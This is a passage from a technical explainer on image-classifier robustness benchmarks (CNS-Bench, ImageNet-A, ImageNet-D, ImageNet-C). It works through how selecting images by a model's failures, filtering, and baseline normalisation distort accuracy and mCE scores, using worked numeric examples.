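| Level 2 | 100 | 360 | 36% |
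| Level 3 | 150 | 510 | 51% |
| Level 4 | 180 | 690 | 69% |
| Level 5 | 170 | 860 | 86% |
| None found | 140 | | |

The running total equals the error rate, so the failure points contain the same information as the accuracy curve. The median failure point is level 3, which is also the level reached by raising distortion until the error rate is 50%. The average can't be calculated because the classifier never failed on 140 photographs, so their failure points are unknown.

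If the builder leaves out the 200 photographs that the model misclassified before any distortion, the finished set has 660 images, including 60 at level 1 and 180 at level 4. Because the set mixes distortion levels, another model's accuracy on it doesn't correspond to any point on that model's accuracy curve.

Real models do recover. Let F(k) be the share of images with a failure point at or below level k, e(k) the error at level k, and r(k) the share of images that the model got wrong at some lower level but gets right at level k. Then

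$$F(k) = e(k) + r(k)$$

Suppose the model misclassifies 560 of 1,000 photographs at least once by level 3, but classifies 50 of those correctly at level 3 itself. It then misclassifies only 510 at that level, so its accuracy is 49%. Calculating accuracy from the level at which each photograph first failed would give 44%.

### Repeated chances to fail

Random distortions can make this gap very large. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of misclassifying a photograph at each of ten levels, purely because of the noise pattern it happens to get. Its accuracy is 95% at every level, so the strength has no effect. Yet the chance of at least one error in ten independent draws is

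$$1-0.95^{10} = 40.1\%$$

and the search reports a failure point for four photographs in ten.

| Number of levels tested | Photographs with a failure point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

A builder who divides the same range into finer steps therefore finds more failures, and finds them at lower strengths. (A whole set that stops at the first measured crossing has a similar bias.)

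Reusing one noise pattern at every level removes most of these extra chances. The builder can also test five patterns per level and count a failure only if the model gets at least three wrong. With a 5% error rate per pattern, this happens by chance about once in 860 times at any one level. Over ten levels, it affects 1.2% of photographs, compared with 40% when each level uses a single new pattern. Testing five patterns requires five times as many classifications.

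The reference model's score on the finished set also depends on which picture the program stores. If the program keeps the picture that caused the error, the model scores 0%. If it instead makes a new picture at the same strength with a new noise pattern, the model in this example scores 95%, which correctly shows that the distortion did little harm.

### Adjustable weather and styles in CNS-Bench

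The largest set with published failure points uses generated pictures. For *CNS-Bench*, its developers started from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a program that produces images from text, and taught it a new "word" for each of 100 ImageNet classes so that its pictures would look more like ImageNet photographs. For every class they then trained 14 small add-ons to the generator's weights, called LoRA adapters. Six add weather or airborne particles (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm), and eight change the style, for instance to a cartoon, a painting or a plush toy. With θ for the generator's original weights, the strength is the multiplier s in

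$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At s = 0 the generator draws an ordinary picture. The developers switch the adapter on only for the last 75% of the drawing process, when the layout is largely settled, so the same fox in the same pose collects more and more snow. They used six scales, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, and 50 random seeds for each class and shift:

$$100 \times 14 \times 50 \times 6 = 420{,}000 \text{ images}$$

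Raising the scale does not always strengthen the shift in a single picture. The developers measured how closely each picture matched a description of the shift, and raising the scale by 0.5 improved the match in 73% of cases. Many mild shifts are hard to see. In a small study, people could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at scale 1.0 and in 84% at 2.5.

*CNS-Bench* also defines the failure point as the first error, but describes each bar of its histograms as the number of misclassified images at that scale. If a model first misclassifies an image at 1.0 and is still wrong at 1.5, the image is counted once under the first definition and at both scales under the second. The bars probably show first failures, because the cartoon histogram peaks at 1.5 while accuracy keeps falling up to 2.5.

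The histograms differ in shape between shifts. Failures in snow build up gradually, but many models fail abruptly under the cartoon style at a scale of about 1.5. The developers suggest that the models may start predicting "comic book", an ImageNet class. If so, some of these failures occur because "comic book" has also become a defensible label, not because the model can't recognise the animal. For the painting style, failures of the transformer DeiT3 rise gradually, whereas those of the convolutional network ConvNeXt jump at 1.5.

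The developers tested more than 40 classifiers. These are the accuracies of seven of them, averaged over all 14 shifts, in per cent:

| Model | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2 | Scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| VMamba | 91 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 73 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
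| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions, starts 6 points behind ConvNeXt-B, draws level at scale 2 and leads by 3 points at 2.5. The order of the models can also change within one shift. Under the painting style, the ordinary ViT loses less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale and more at a high one. A test at a single strength would have missed this change. Under the cartoon style, the order stays the same at every scale.

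### How a filter can flatter the models

A strong adapter can turn a fox into a shapeless patch of snow, so *CNS-Bench* filters out pictures that no longer show their class. The usual filter uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches the text "A picture of a fox". *CNS-Bench* combines four checks. Two compare the picture with a text, one that names only the class and one that also names the shift. The other two compare it with its unshifted version, one using CLIP features and the other DINOv2 features. The filter removes a picture if two of the four checks flag it.

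On pictures that people had labelled, the simpler filter removed 90% of those that had lost their class, and the combined filter removed 88%. However, the simpler filter also removed 36% of the valid pictures, compared with 12% for the combined one.

These wrongful removals raise accuracy if the filter tends to remove pictures that are also hard for classifiers. Suppose a model correctly classifies 720 of the 900 valid pictures at a high scale, or 80%, but only 60% of those that a filter wrongly removes. Its accuracy rises to 82.7% if the filter removes 12% of the valid pictures, and to 91.3% if it removes 36%. Random removals would have left it at 80%. The developers found the same effect with a ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell less with the simpler filter than on the pictures that people had checked. With the combined filter, its accuracy fell by about as much as on the checked pictures.

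Removing whole series discards more pictures than removing only those that fail the filter. If a picture failed at one scale, the developers dropped every picture made from that seed, so that all scales had the same seeds. They kept 32,028 of the 70,000 series (46%), or 192,168 pictures across six scales. Each valid series has five shifted pictures, and a mistake on any of them removes the series. With a 12% chance of a mistake on each picture, independent mistakes would remove 47% of valid series. Mistakes on similar pictures are not independent, so the true share is probably lower, but it could still be several times the share of series that had really lost their class at some scale. People checked 300 of the remaining pictures and judged 3 to show the wrong class, but the check did not measure how many valid pictures had been removed.

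The filter may also favour some models over others. The developers built it without models trained on ImageNet, because those would have shaped a test meant for ImageNet classifiers. But the filter keeps a series only if it still looks right according to features from CLIP and DINOv2, which are also among the models tested. These two lose 5 and 6 points between scales 0 and 2.5 in the table above, compared with 14 for ConvNeXt-B. They may well be more robust, but without accuracies on the removed pictures, nobody can tell how much of their lead comes from the filter.

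### Two equal models, one used for selection

Keeping only images that a model recognises raises that model's score, while keeping images it gets wrong lowers it. A simple example can be used to calculate the loss. Suppose two models, A and B, are each 70% accurate on 1,000 photographs. Each model has a 90% chance of classifying a photograph correctly if it is in the easy half of the set, and a 50% chance if it is in the hard half. Their errors are otherwise independent. The builder keeps the photographs that A gets wrong.

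| | Photographs | A wrong (kept) | B right on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| Hard | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 170 |

A scores 0% and B scores 170 out of 300, or 56.7%, although the two are equally good. The photographs are harder than average, because five sixths of them are hard instead of half, and this accounts for B's fall from 70% to 56.7%. The rest of A's fall comes from selecting only photographs that A got wrong.

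The same calculation works for any mixture of difficulties. If p is the chance that either model is right on a given photograph, with average μ and variance σ² over the collection, B's expected accuracy on A's failures is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-p)\,p]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

In the example, μ is 0.7 and σ² is 0.04, which again gives 56.7%. If all photographs were equally difficult, σ² would be zero and B would still score 70%. The selected set would then look extremely hard for A but be no harder than a random sample for any other model.

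Now suppose B shares some of A's errors because it gives the same answer as A on a random half of the photographs and decides independently on the rest. B is still 70% accurate on the whole collection, but its accuracy on A's failures falls by half, to 28.3%. If B always agreed with A, it would score 0% on those failures.

A third model, C, classifies 80% of easy photographs and 40% of hard ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Its errors are unrelated to A's, and it scores 46.7% on the images A gets wrong. C scores 18 points higher than B on this selected set but would score 10 points lower on a random sample, because B's score on the selected set depends on its similarity to A as well as its accuracy.

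### Unaltered photographs: ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), contains real photographs with no added distortion, so its difficulty comes entirely from the choice of pictures. The researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes for which mistaking one for another would be a serious error, and downloaded photographs mainly from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They then ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph, and kept the photograph only if both networks were wrong on all ten crops and neither gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

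A photograph stays in the set only if the model misclassifies every crop of it, so the photographs that remain are rarely there because of one unlucky crop. In a search for failure points, by contrast, a single unlucky draw is enough to record a failure, and repeated draws make this more likely.

Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were so common that Hendrycks and colleagues allowed each to appear at most 15 times on a shortlist, and then picked clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, they report how many photographs were left after each step:

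| Step | Dragonfly photographs |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Misclassified under the ten-crop and confidence rules | 8,925 |
| After limiting repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Chosen by hand | 80 |

The final ImageNet-A set has 7,500 photographs. Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Its weights were not used to select the pictures, so the errors are not limited to the two networks used for selection. A DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design, also scored about 2%.

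Models less similar to ResNet-50 did better. A ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, a ResNet-152 with redesigned blocks 22.4%, and the transformer DeiT-base 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better architectures are a promising way to improve robustness. The two-model example suggests another reason for this pattern, because a network that processes images differently from ResNet-50 would score higher on this set even if it were no more accurate overall. Their results can't separate the two effects. Doing so would require testing whether the ResNets score higher than DeiT on a matching set selected using DeiT.

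Hendrycks and colleagues had attributed the errors to several causes, including confusing backgrounds. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) responded by testing how much the background matters. (This is not the group that built LAION-C.) Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the researchers classified only the contents of the box.

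| Model | Whole photograph | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81% | 29.42% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |

ResNeXt-50, which had no part in the selection, gained about as much from cropping as ResNet-50 did. This suggests that ResNet-50 did not gain simply because any change to a picture gives it a new chance on images chosen for its failures. Cropping enlarges the object as well as removing the background. When Li and colleagues kept the object at roughly its original size, ResNet-50 still reached 16.94%, so removing the background explains about two thirds of its gain.

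Li and colleagues then built a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which the object fills a normal share of the picture. They again selected by failure, discarding every crop that ResNet-50 could recognise. On the remaining 3,286 photographs, ResNet-50 again scored 0.00%, and the best model scored 49.57%. Two trained human annotators scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Li and colleagues conclude that the models remain far from human performance. However, the second selection was based on a network's errors rather than human errors, so the gap between models and people is wider than it would be on a random sample of crops, especially for ResNet-50 and related models.

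### Shared failures: ImageNet-D

A builder can avoid depending on one network by keeping only the images that several models all get wrong. In the two-model example, selecting with four independent models like A would leave about 31 of the 1,000 photographs, nearly all of them hard. Another equally good model would score 50% on these, compared with 51.5% on images selected by two models and 56.7% on images selected by one. The first few models account for most of the drop, since the score can't fall below the accuracy on hard photographs.

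In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) similarly found that accuracy fell as more models were used to select the images, though more slowly beyond four. They used Stable Diffusion to draw objects from 113 classes against 468 backgrounds, in 47 textures and in 32 materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field or a backpack made of leather. They varied the number of selecting models from one to eight, kept the images that all of them misclassified, and tested three other models on those images.

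They settled on four, and after people had checked the pictures, 4,835 remained. These are some accuracies of models that took no part in the selection:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 12.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 12.00% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 71.96% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the varied backgrounds, textures and materials, but their measurements point at least as much to the selection. Before selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 94% of the generated pictures correctly, so unusual backgrounds and materials seldom caused errors. When they applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09% on the resulting failures, LLaVA 41.43% and MiniGPT-4 65.22%, all lower than on ImageNet-D. They take this as evidence that generated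 pictures reveal shared failures about as well as real ones do. The result equally shows that selecting failures is enough to produce such scores from ordinary photographs.

Three of the four models used to select the images were versions of CLIP, and the fourth was trained on ImageNet. The remaining CLIP models scored about 22%, while the convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet scored between 8 and 13%, even though the selection might be expected to lower CLIP scores most. Either CLIP was well ahead on the generated pictures before the selection, or the one ImageNet-trained selector lowered the scores of similar models more than the CLIP selectors lowered those of other CLIP models. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the full pool only for CLIP ViT-L/14, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

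The scores of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures in words, can't be compared with the other models' scores because each question offered them just two classes, the correct one and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated most likely. Guessing gives 50%, and LLaVA's 49.65% is no better than that. The wrong class also came from one of the models used to select the images, so a model that confuses the same classes as CLIP was always offered the error it was most likely to make.

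### Is the set fair to the selecting model?

The most systematic test of this question comes from language research, where selecting examples by model failure was common earlier than in image research. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models in turn to select test questions, then compared how all 18 performed on them.

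Phang and colleagues used AFLite, a procedure that removes easy questions over several rounds. The selecting model first turns every question into a list of numbers. In each round, AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data in this form and removes the test questions that most of them answer correctly. Phang and colleagues trained the models they evaluated separately from the versions that did the selecting, so any disadvantage had to come from their common origin and not from identical weights.

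Selecting examples with a stronger model produced sets that were harder for all models. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90% before selection. After selection with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%.

The models' ranking changed depending on which model made the selection. Some change is unavoidable, because when all scores lie between 35 and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. But models usually dropped several places when a version of themselves had made the selection, except for the weakest ones, which had no room to fall. None rose, though some should have if chance had been the only cause.

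Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, RoBERTa-Large. On two such sets, that model scored clearly below chance, while most others scored close to chance. A below-chance score is a useful warning for image sets too, because a model that simply can't recognize the object should still guess right sometimes. A lower score suggests that the images were selected using the errors of that model or a closely related one.

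Stronger models still tended to do better on the sets that people had written, and Phang and colleagues consider selection by model failure a workable way to make tests harder, as long as researchers evaluate many models and don't judge a set's difficulty by the score of the model that selected it. They also suggest selecting with several diverse models. Researchers haven't yet measured the size of these effects in the same way for image classifiers, but the cause, errors that models share, isn't specific to language.

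### Wrong labels among the failures

Phang and colleagues also found a problem that using more selecting models doesn't solve. In two of their datasets, five people had labelled each question, and the stronger the selecting model, the less these people had agreed on the questions that remained after selection. Such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

A good model can hardly avoid this. When a photograph labelled "ambulance" shows a delivery van, a model that correctly answers "van" counts as wrong, and the photograph enters the set. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong in this way, and the model fails on all of these photographs as well as on its true errors:

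| Accuracy on correctly labelled photographs | Wrong labels among the failures | Score of a perfect classifier on the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 94% |
| 90% | 17% | 83% |
| 97% | 40% | 60% |

When a better model selects the images, a larger share of its apparent failures are label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which repeats ImageNet-A's ten-crop rule with eight selecting models, reports that selecting images by model failure increases the share of label errors in vision benchmarks. Checking the images by hand reduces the problem. Li and colleagues removed only 127 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs (1.7%). These photographs showed objects of several classes, lacked the labelled object, or showed an object that volunteers could not recognize even when they knew the label.

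The label check should include a sample of the photographs where the selecting model's answer matched the label. If people check only the failures, they raise the model's measured accuracy each time they change a label to match its answer, but they miss the photographs where a wrong label matched the model's wrong answer.

### Quieter selections

Selection can also happen before any distortion. Many builders start with only the photographs that the reference model classifies correctly, so that later errors seem to come from the distortion. In the two-model example, A classifies 700 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. On those 700, A scores 100% and B scores 75.7%, although the two models are equally accurate overall.

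A's perfect score is partly luck, which may not last. Suppose the builder makes a harmless change, such as a slightly different crop, and A's result on each photograph is independent of its earlier result. A's accuracy would drop from 100% to 75.7%, and the builder would record a loss of 24 points even though the change did no damage on average. Real models give related answers to related crops, so the artificial loss would be smaller, but it would affect the reference model more than others.

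*CNS-Bench* made a selection of this kind when building the labelled collection for testing its filter. Its supplement reports generating 4,000 series with snow and cartoon shifts, then dropping those in which the unshifted picture matched its class poorly or a classifier got it wrong, which left 2,966. At the strongest scale, 2,110 of these pictures still counted as showing their class. The filter's error rates of 12 and 36% therefore apply to series that began with an easily recognised picture. The filter could wrongly remove a larger share of pictures that are unusual from the start.

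Builders can select distortions in the same way, by trying many and dropping those that prove too easy, as Lim and colleagues did with ImageNet-C's corruptions. Suppose a builder tries 20 distortions, and two equally robust models average 60% accuracy over all of them. Accuracy varies between distortions with a standard deviation of 8 points for reasons the models share and 6 points for reasons specific to each model. If the builder keeps the ten distortions on which one model does worst, that model's average falls to about 52%, but the other's falls only to about 55%. This 3-point difference comes entirely from how the distortions were chosen. The average also now measures accuracy on distortions that one model handles badly, rather than on distortions in general.

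Selecting images by model failure shrinks some classes more than others. If the reference model fails on 400 of 1,000 cats and on 40 of 1,000 cars, cats make up 91% of the selected set. A model that scores 30% on these cats and 80% on these cars has an accuracy of 34.5% averaged over images, but 55% averaged over the two classes. A program that always answers "cat" would score 91% averaged over images. In ImageNet-D, a few classes supply many images and many classes supply few, and Zhang and colleagues report accuracy averaged over images. The filter in CNS-Bench also removes more images from some shifts than from others. Each shift began with 30,000 images and kept about 13,700 on average, but the developers guarantee only 5,000 per shift. An average over all the remaining images gives more weight to the shifts that lost fewer images.

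Averaging within each class and then across classes corrects the class weights but not the selection of images within each class. Limiting the number of images per class or per confusion, as ImageNet-A does, keeps a few common errors from filling the set. Choosing classes for reasons unrelated to the reference model's accuracy also helps. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues left out overlapping classes, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes whose appearance has changed since 2012, such as "iPod".

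### Keeping the selection visible

The simplest remedy is to rank only models that had no part in selecting the images. The builder can still publish the selecting models' scores on those images as a check that the selection worked. Like a group of reference models, the selecting models should differ in architecture and training, because a model that resembles none of them may still have an advantage over one that resembles most of them. If a selecting model has to be ranked, the builder can repeat the selection without it and test it on the new set. If its rank rises sharply, its part in the original selection was lowering its rank.

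A randomly chosen comparison set shows how much selection affects the models' accuracy. The builder draws it from the same pool, applies the same distortions and label-validity checks, and reports every model's accuracy on both sets. In the two-model example, A would score 0% and B 56.7% on the selected photographs, but both would score about 70% on the random ones. For ImageNet-D, a random sample of the generated pictures would have shown whether CLIP's lead existed before selection.

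A builder can also combine the two sets. Suppose the set includes all 300 photographs that A gets wrong and 100 chosen at random from the 700 that it gets right. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the original collection gives, for any model,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.3 \times \text{accuracy on A's failures} + 0.7 \times \text{accuracy on A's successes}$$

For A this is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100% = 70%, and for B it is 0.3 × 56.7% + 0.7 × 75.7% = 70%. The two are equal again, even though three quarters of the photographs in the set are A's failures. The method loses precision because each of the 100 successes stands for seven photographs. Their sampling error alone adds about 3 points to the uncertainty of B's overall accuracy. The method fails if the builder has thrown the successes away or doesn't know how many there were.

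The builder should therefore record every exclusion, the reason for it, the program or person responsible, and the number of images before and after, separately for each class and distortion. The dragonfly figures are a good example, but they cover only one of the 200 classes. The CNS-Bench paper reports how many images were generated and kept, and explains the filter. However, not all the removed images were published, so nobody else can measure how the removals affect a new model's results.

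Excluding even a small share of the images can change measured accuracy. In one comparison from *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a model scored 62.5% on 5,464 images with their original labels. Dropping the 697 images without an ImageNet class, on which the model had scored 50.8%, raised its accuracy by 1.7 points. An earlier version of the analysis had reported a 2.7-point difference between the original labels and a stricter scoring, but most of that difference came from dropping these images. The analysis could be corrected only because the record still showed which images had been dropped.

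## What the accuracy figures show and do not show

### An error rate the builder chose

Suppose a builder raises the noise until a ResNet-50 misclassifies half of the calibration images, and then reports that the network scores 50% on the finished set. The builder chose that score by setting the target error rate, so it is not a finding about the network. With a target of 30%, the same network would have scored 70%. If it scores 46% or 54% on fresh images, the difference from 50% shows how well the builder calibrated the set, not how robust the network is.

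Other models' accuracy on the same images is a finding, because the builder did not set it. If a transformer scores 62% where the ResNet-50 scores 50%, it is 12 points better on these images. Comparisons between distortions depend on the reference model, because its accuracy determines the strength of each distortion. Suppose the transformer scores 70% on fog and 54% on blur, each at the strength where the ResNet-50 scores 50%. Blur is harder for the transformer at these strengths, but may not be at others. If the reference model had been worse at fog, the builder would have chosen thinner fog, and the transformer would have scored above 70%.

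The distortion strength at which a model reaches the target error is also a finding, including for the reference model. If the ResNet-50 reaches 50% error at a noise standard deviation of 0.18 and the transformer reaches it at 0.26, the transformer tolerates about 1.4 times as much noise. When this strength is given in a physical unit, such as metres of visibility, it may be the most useful number in the test.

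The accuracy curve shows how quickly accuracy falls as distortion increases, which neither figure does. One model might score 80, 75, 50, 20 and 12% at five increasing noise levels, and another 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40%. Both reach the 50% target at level 3, but at level 4 the first loses 30 percentage points and the second loses 5.

Selecting images because a model misclassifies them visibly affects later results. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the accuracy of ImageNet models on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes. Models weaker than ResNet-50, the network used to select the images, scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50, each additional point on ordinary pictures came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The slope changes at ResNet-50's accuracy,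 so the rapid gains beyond it partly reflect how the images were selected.

### ImageNet-C's two error scores

ImageNet-C has no target error rate, but its scores also depend on a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. With E for the top-1 error of model f on corruption type c at severity level s, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

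The average over the 15 corruption types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. It is usually given in per cent, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100 and lower is better. The relative corruption error uses only the errors that the corruption adds to those on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

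(The original formula has no inner brackets and could mean that the clean error is subtracted only once. The published values fit only the version above.)

Under Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five levels and ResNet-50's averages about 70.9%, which gives ResNet-50 a CE of 80. On clean images, their errors are 43.5% and 23.9%. The noise therefore adds 45.1 points to AlexNet's error and 47.0 to ResNet-50's, which gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 104.

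These are some of the results from 2019:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, while the relative mCE got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement and that robustness itself had barely changed. Some designs did better on both scores. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE.

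The relative score penalizes accurate models because they have more accuracy to lose. Under impulse noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5 to 7.7% and ResNet-50's from 76.1 to about 23%. ResNet-50 is still right three times as often, and it keeps about 31% of its clean accuracy, against AlexNet's 14%. Yet its relative CE is 107, because it lost more points. A classifier that gave every image the same label would lose no accuracy and get a perfect relative score of 0. The relative mCE is therefore not enough on its own to judge robustness, and the claim that robustness had not improved depends on counting the points lost rather than the share of accuracy kept.

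### What dividing by a baseline corrects and distorts

Some corruption types are much harder than others. AlexNet's error is 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under added brightness. Dividing a classifier's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption puts the results on one scale before averaging, so a CE of 80 always means a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet made.

But the division also changes how much each error counts. One percentage point of error adds 1/56.5 to the brightness score and 1/92.3 to the impulse noise score, so it counts 1.6 times as much under brightness. Nobody chose this weight for its importance. It follows from what AlexNet happened to find easy. Suppose two models have these errors:

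| | Brightness | Impulse noise | Plain average | Average CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 30% | 80% | 55.0% | 69.9 |
| Model Q | 40% | 68% | 54.0% | 72.2 |

P has the better score even though Q makes fewer errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. Dividing by the errors of an always-wrong baseline would give the plain average, and Q would rank first. The choice of baseline can therefore change which model ranks higher when two models are close.

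Small denominators cause more trouble in the relative score. JPEG compression adds only 17.2 points to AlexNet's error, which is the denominator for this distortion type. It adds 39.5 points to the error of SqueezeNet, a small network with about the same clean error, giving it a relative CE of 229. This one type contributes more than 15 of the 117.9 points in SqueezeNet's relative mCE.

Scores with the same name may also have different baselines. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) computes mCE relative to the CLIP model ViT-L/14. *VLM-RobustBench* computes it for 49 distortions relative to its own reference model, and the best model on one set of questions scores 62.9. Neither result is comparable with an AlexNet-based score. *VLM-RobustBench* also has a relative measure, which divides a model's loss by what the picture contributes to its answers, and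 the two measures rank the models differently. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) handles this well by giving the plain average error beside the mCE. It also names the source of its AlexNet figures, because researchers had prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for its large vision transformer, also called DINOv3, the lowest of the nine recent networks it compares. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using ImageNet.

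Part of the fall in mCE from 76.7 to 19.6 comes from better clean accuracy, and that part can be separated out using AlexNet's published errors. If corruptions did no harm, a model's error on every corruption type would equal its clean error. Dividing that clean error by each of AlexNet's 15 errors and averaging the results gives an mCE of 1.29 times the clean error. Any mCE above this value comes from the corruptions.

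| Network | Clean error | mCE if corruptions did no harm | Actual mCE | Added by corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.3 | 100.0 | 43.7 |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 23.9% | 30.9 | 76.7 | 45.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9% | 14.1 | 30.0 | 15.9 |
| PEcore | 10.7% | 13.8 | 22.7 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 | 12.7% | 16.4 | 24.1 | 7.7 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6% | 15.0 | 19.6 | 4.6 |

The 2019 finding no longer describes the best models. The last column hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50, but the value for DINOv3 is about a tenth as large. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the differences among the recent networks, since SigLIP 2 makes fewer clean errors than DINOv3 but loses more than three times as much to the corruptions. The calculation assumes that *DINOv3* used the published AlexNet errors.

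These results do not show that the new networks would perform equally well on unfamiliar distortions. Li and colleagues' search of web pictures for LAION-C suggests that such models may have been trained on images with similar noise and blur. The new networks also received images enlarged to 448 or 512 pixels, which differs from the 2019 protocol. The researchers used the same validation photographs that ImageNet-C distorts to choose among 30 training settings, but choosing among so few can hardly have changed the scores much.

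Some newer papers give accuracies instead of mCE. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP averages 25.7% over the 15 types, and the proposed adaptation method raises this to 26.3%. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), fully trained vision transformers score between 71 and 75%. The gap reflects different models and testing methods, so it is not evidence of progress. Even for one architecture, accuracy depends heavily on the distortion levels tested. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages about 39% over all five levels, based on the 2019 errors, but Press and colleagues measured 18.0% at level 5 alone.

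### An average depends on the levels chosen

The choice of levels can also decide which of two models wins. Suppose two models have these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 72 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 38 |

Their averages depend on where the test stops:

| Levels included | Model A | Model B | Leader |
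|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 70.0 | 65.3 | A |
| 1 to 4 | 62.5 | 61.5 | A |
| 1 to 5 | 54.0 | 56.8 | B |
| 3 only | 60.0 | 60.0 | neither |

Each of these averages is correct, but reporting only one would hide that the curves cross, with A better under light distortion and B better under heavy distortion. *CNS-Bench* found that real rankings also change in this way with image contrast.

Leaving out a distortion level can change which model leads, even when there is a good reason to leave it out. *SwordBench* reasonably excludes level 5, but doing the same for these two models would turn B's lead of 2.8 points into a lead of 1 point for A. Readers can only notice this if they have the accuracy at every level, including the excluded one.

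The spacing of the distortion levels implicitly weights the average. If a builder inserts two more levels between 1 and 2, mild distortion makes up four of seven levels instead of two of five. If A's accuracies at the new levels are 76% and 74%, and B's are 69% and 67%, both models now average exactly 60%, although neither model has changed.

### Why a benchmark average is not a failure rate

The ImageNet-C scores don't follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's own definition of robustness, which weights corruptions by how often they occur. The scores weight the five severity levels equally and, apart from dividing by AlexNet's errors, the 15 corruption types equally too. Four of the 15 types are blurs, a share that isn't based on how often cameras produce blurred pictures.

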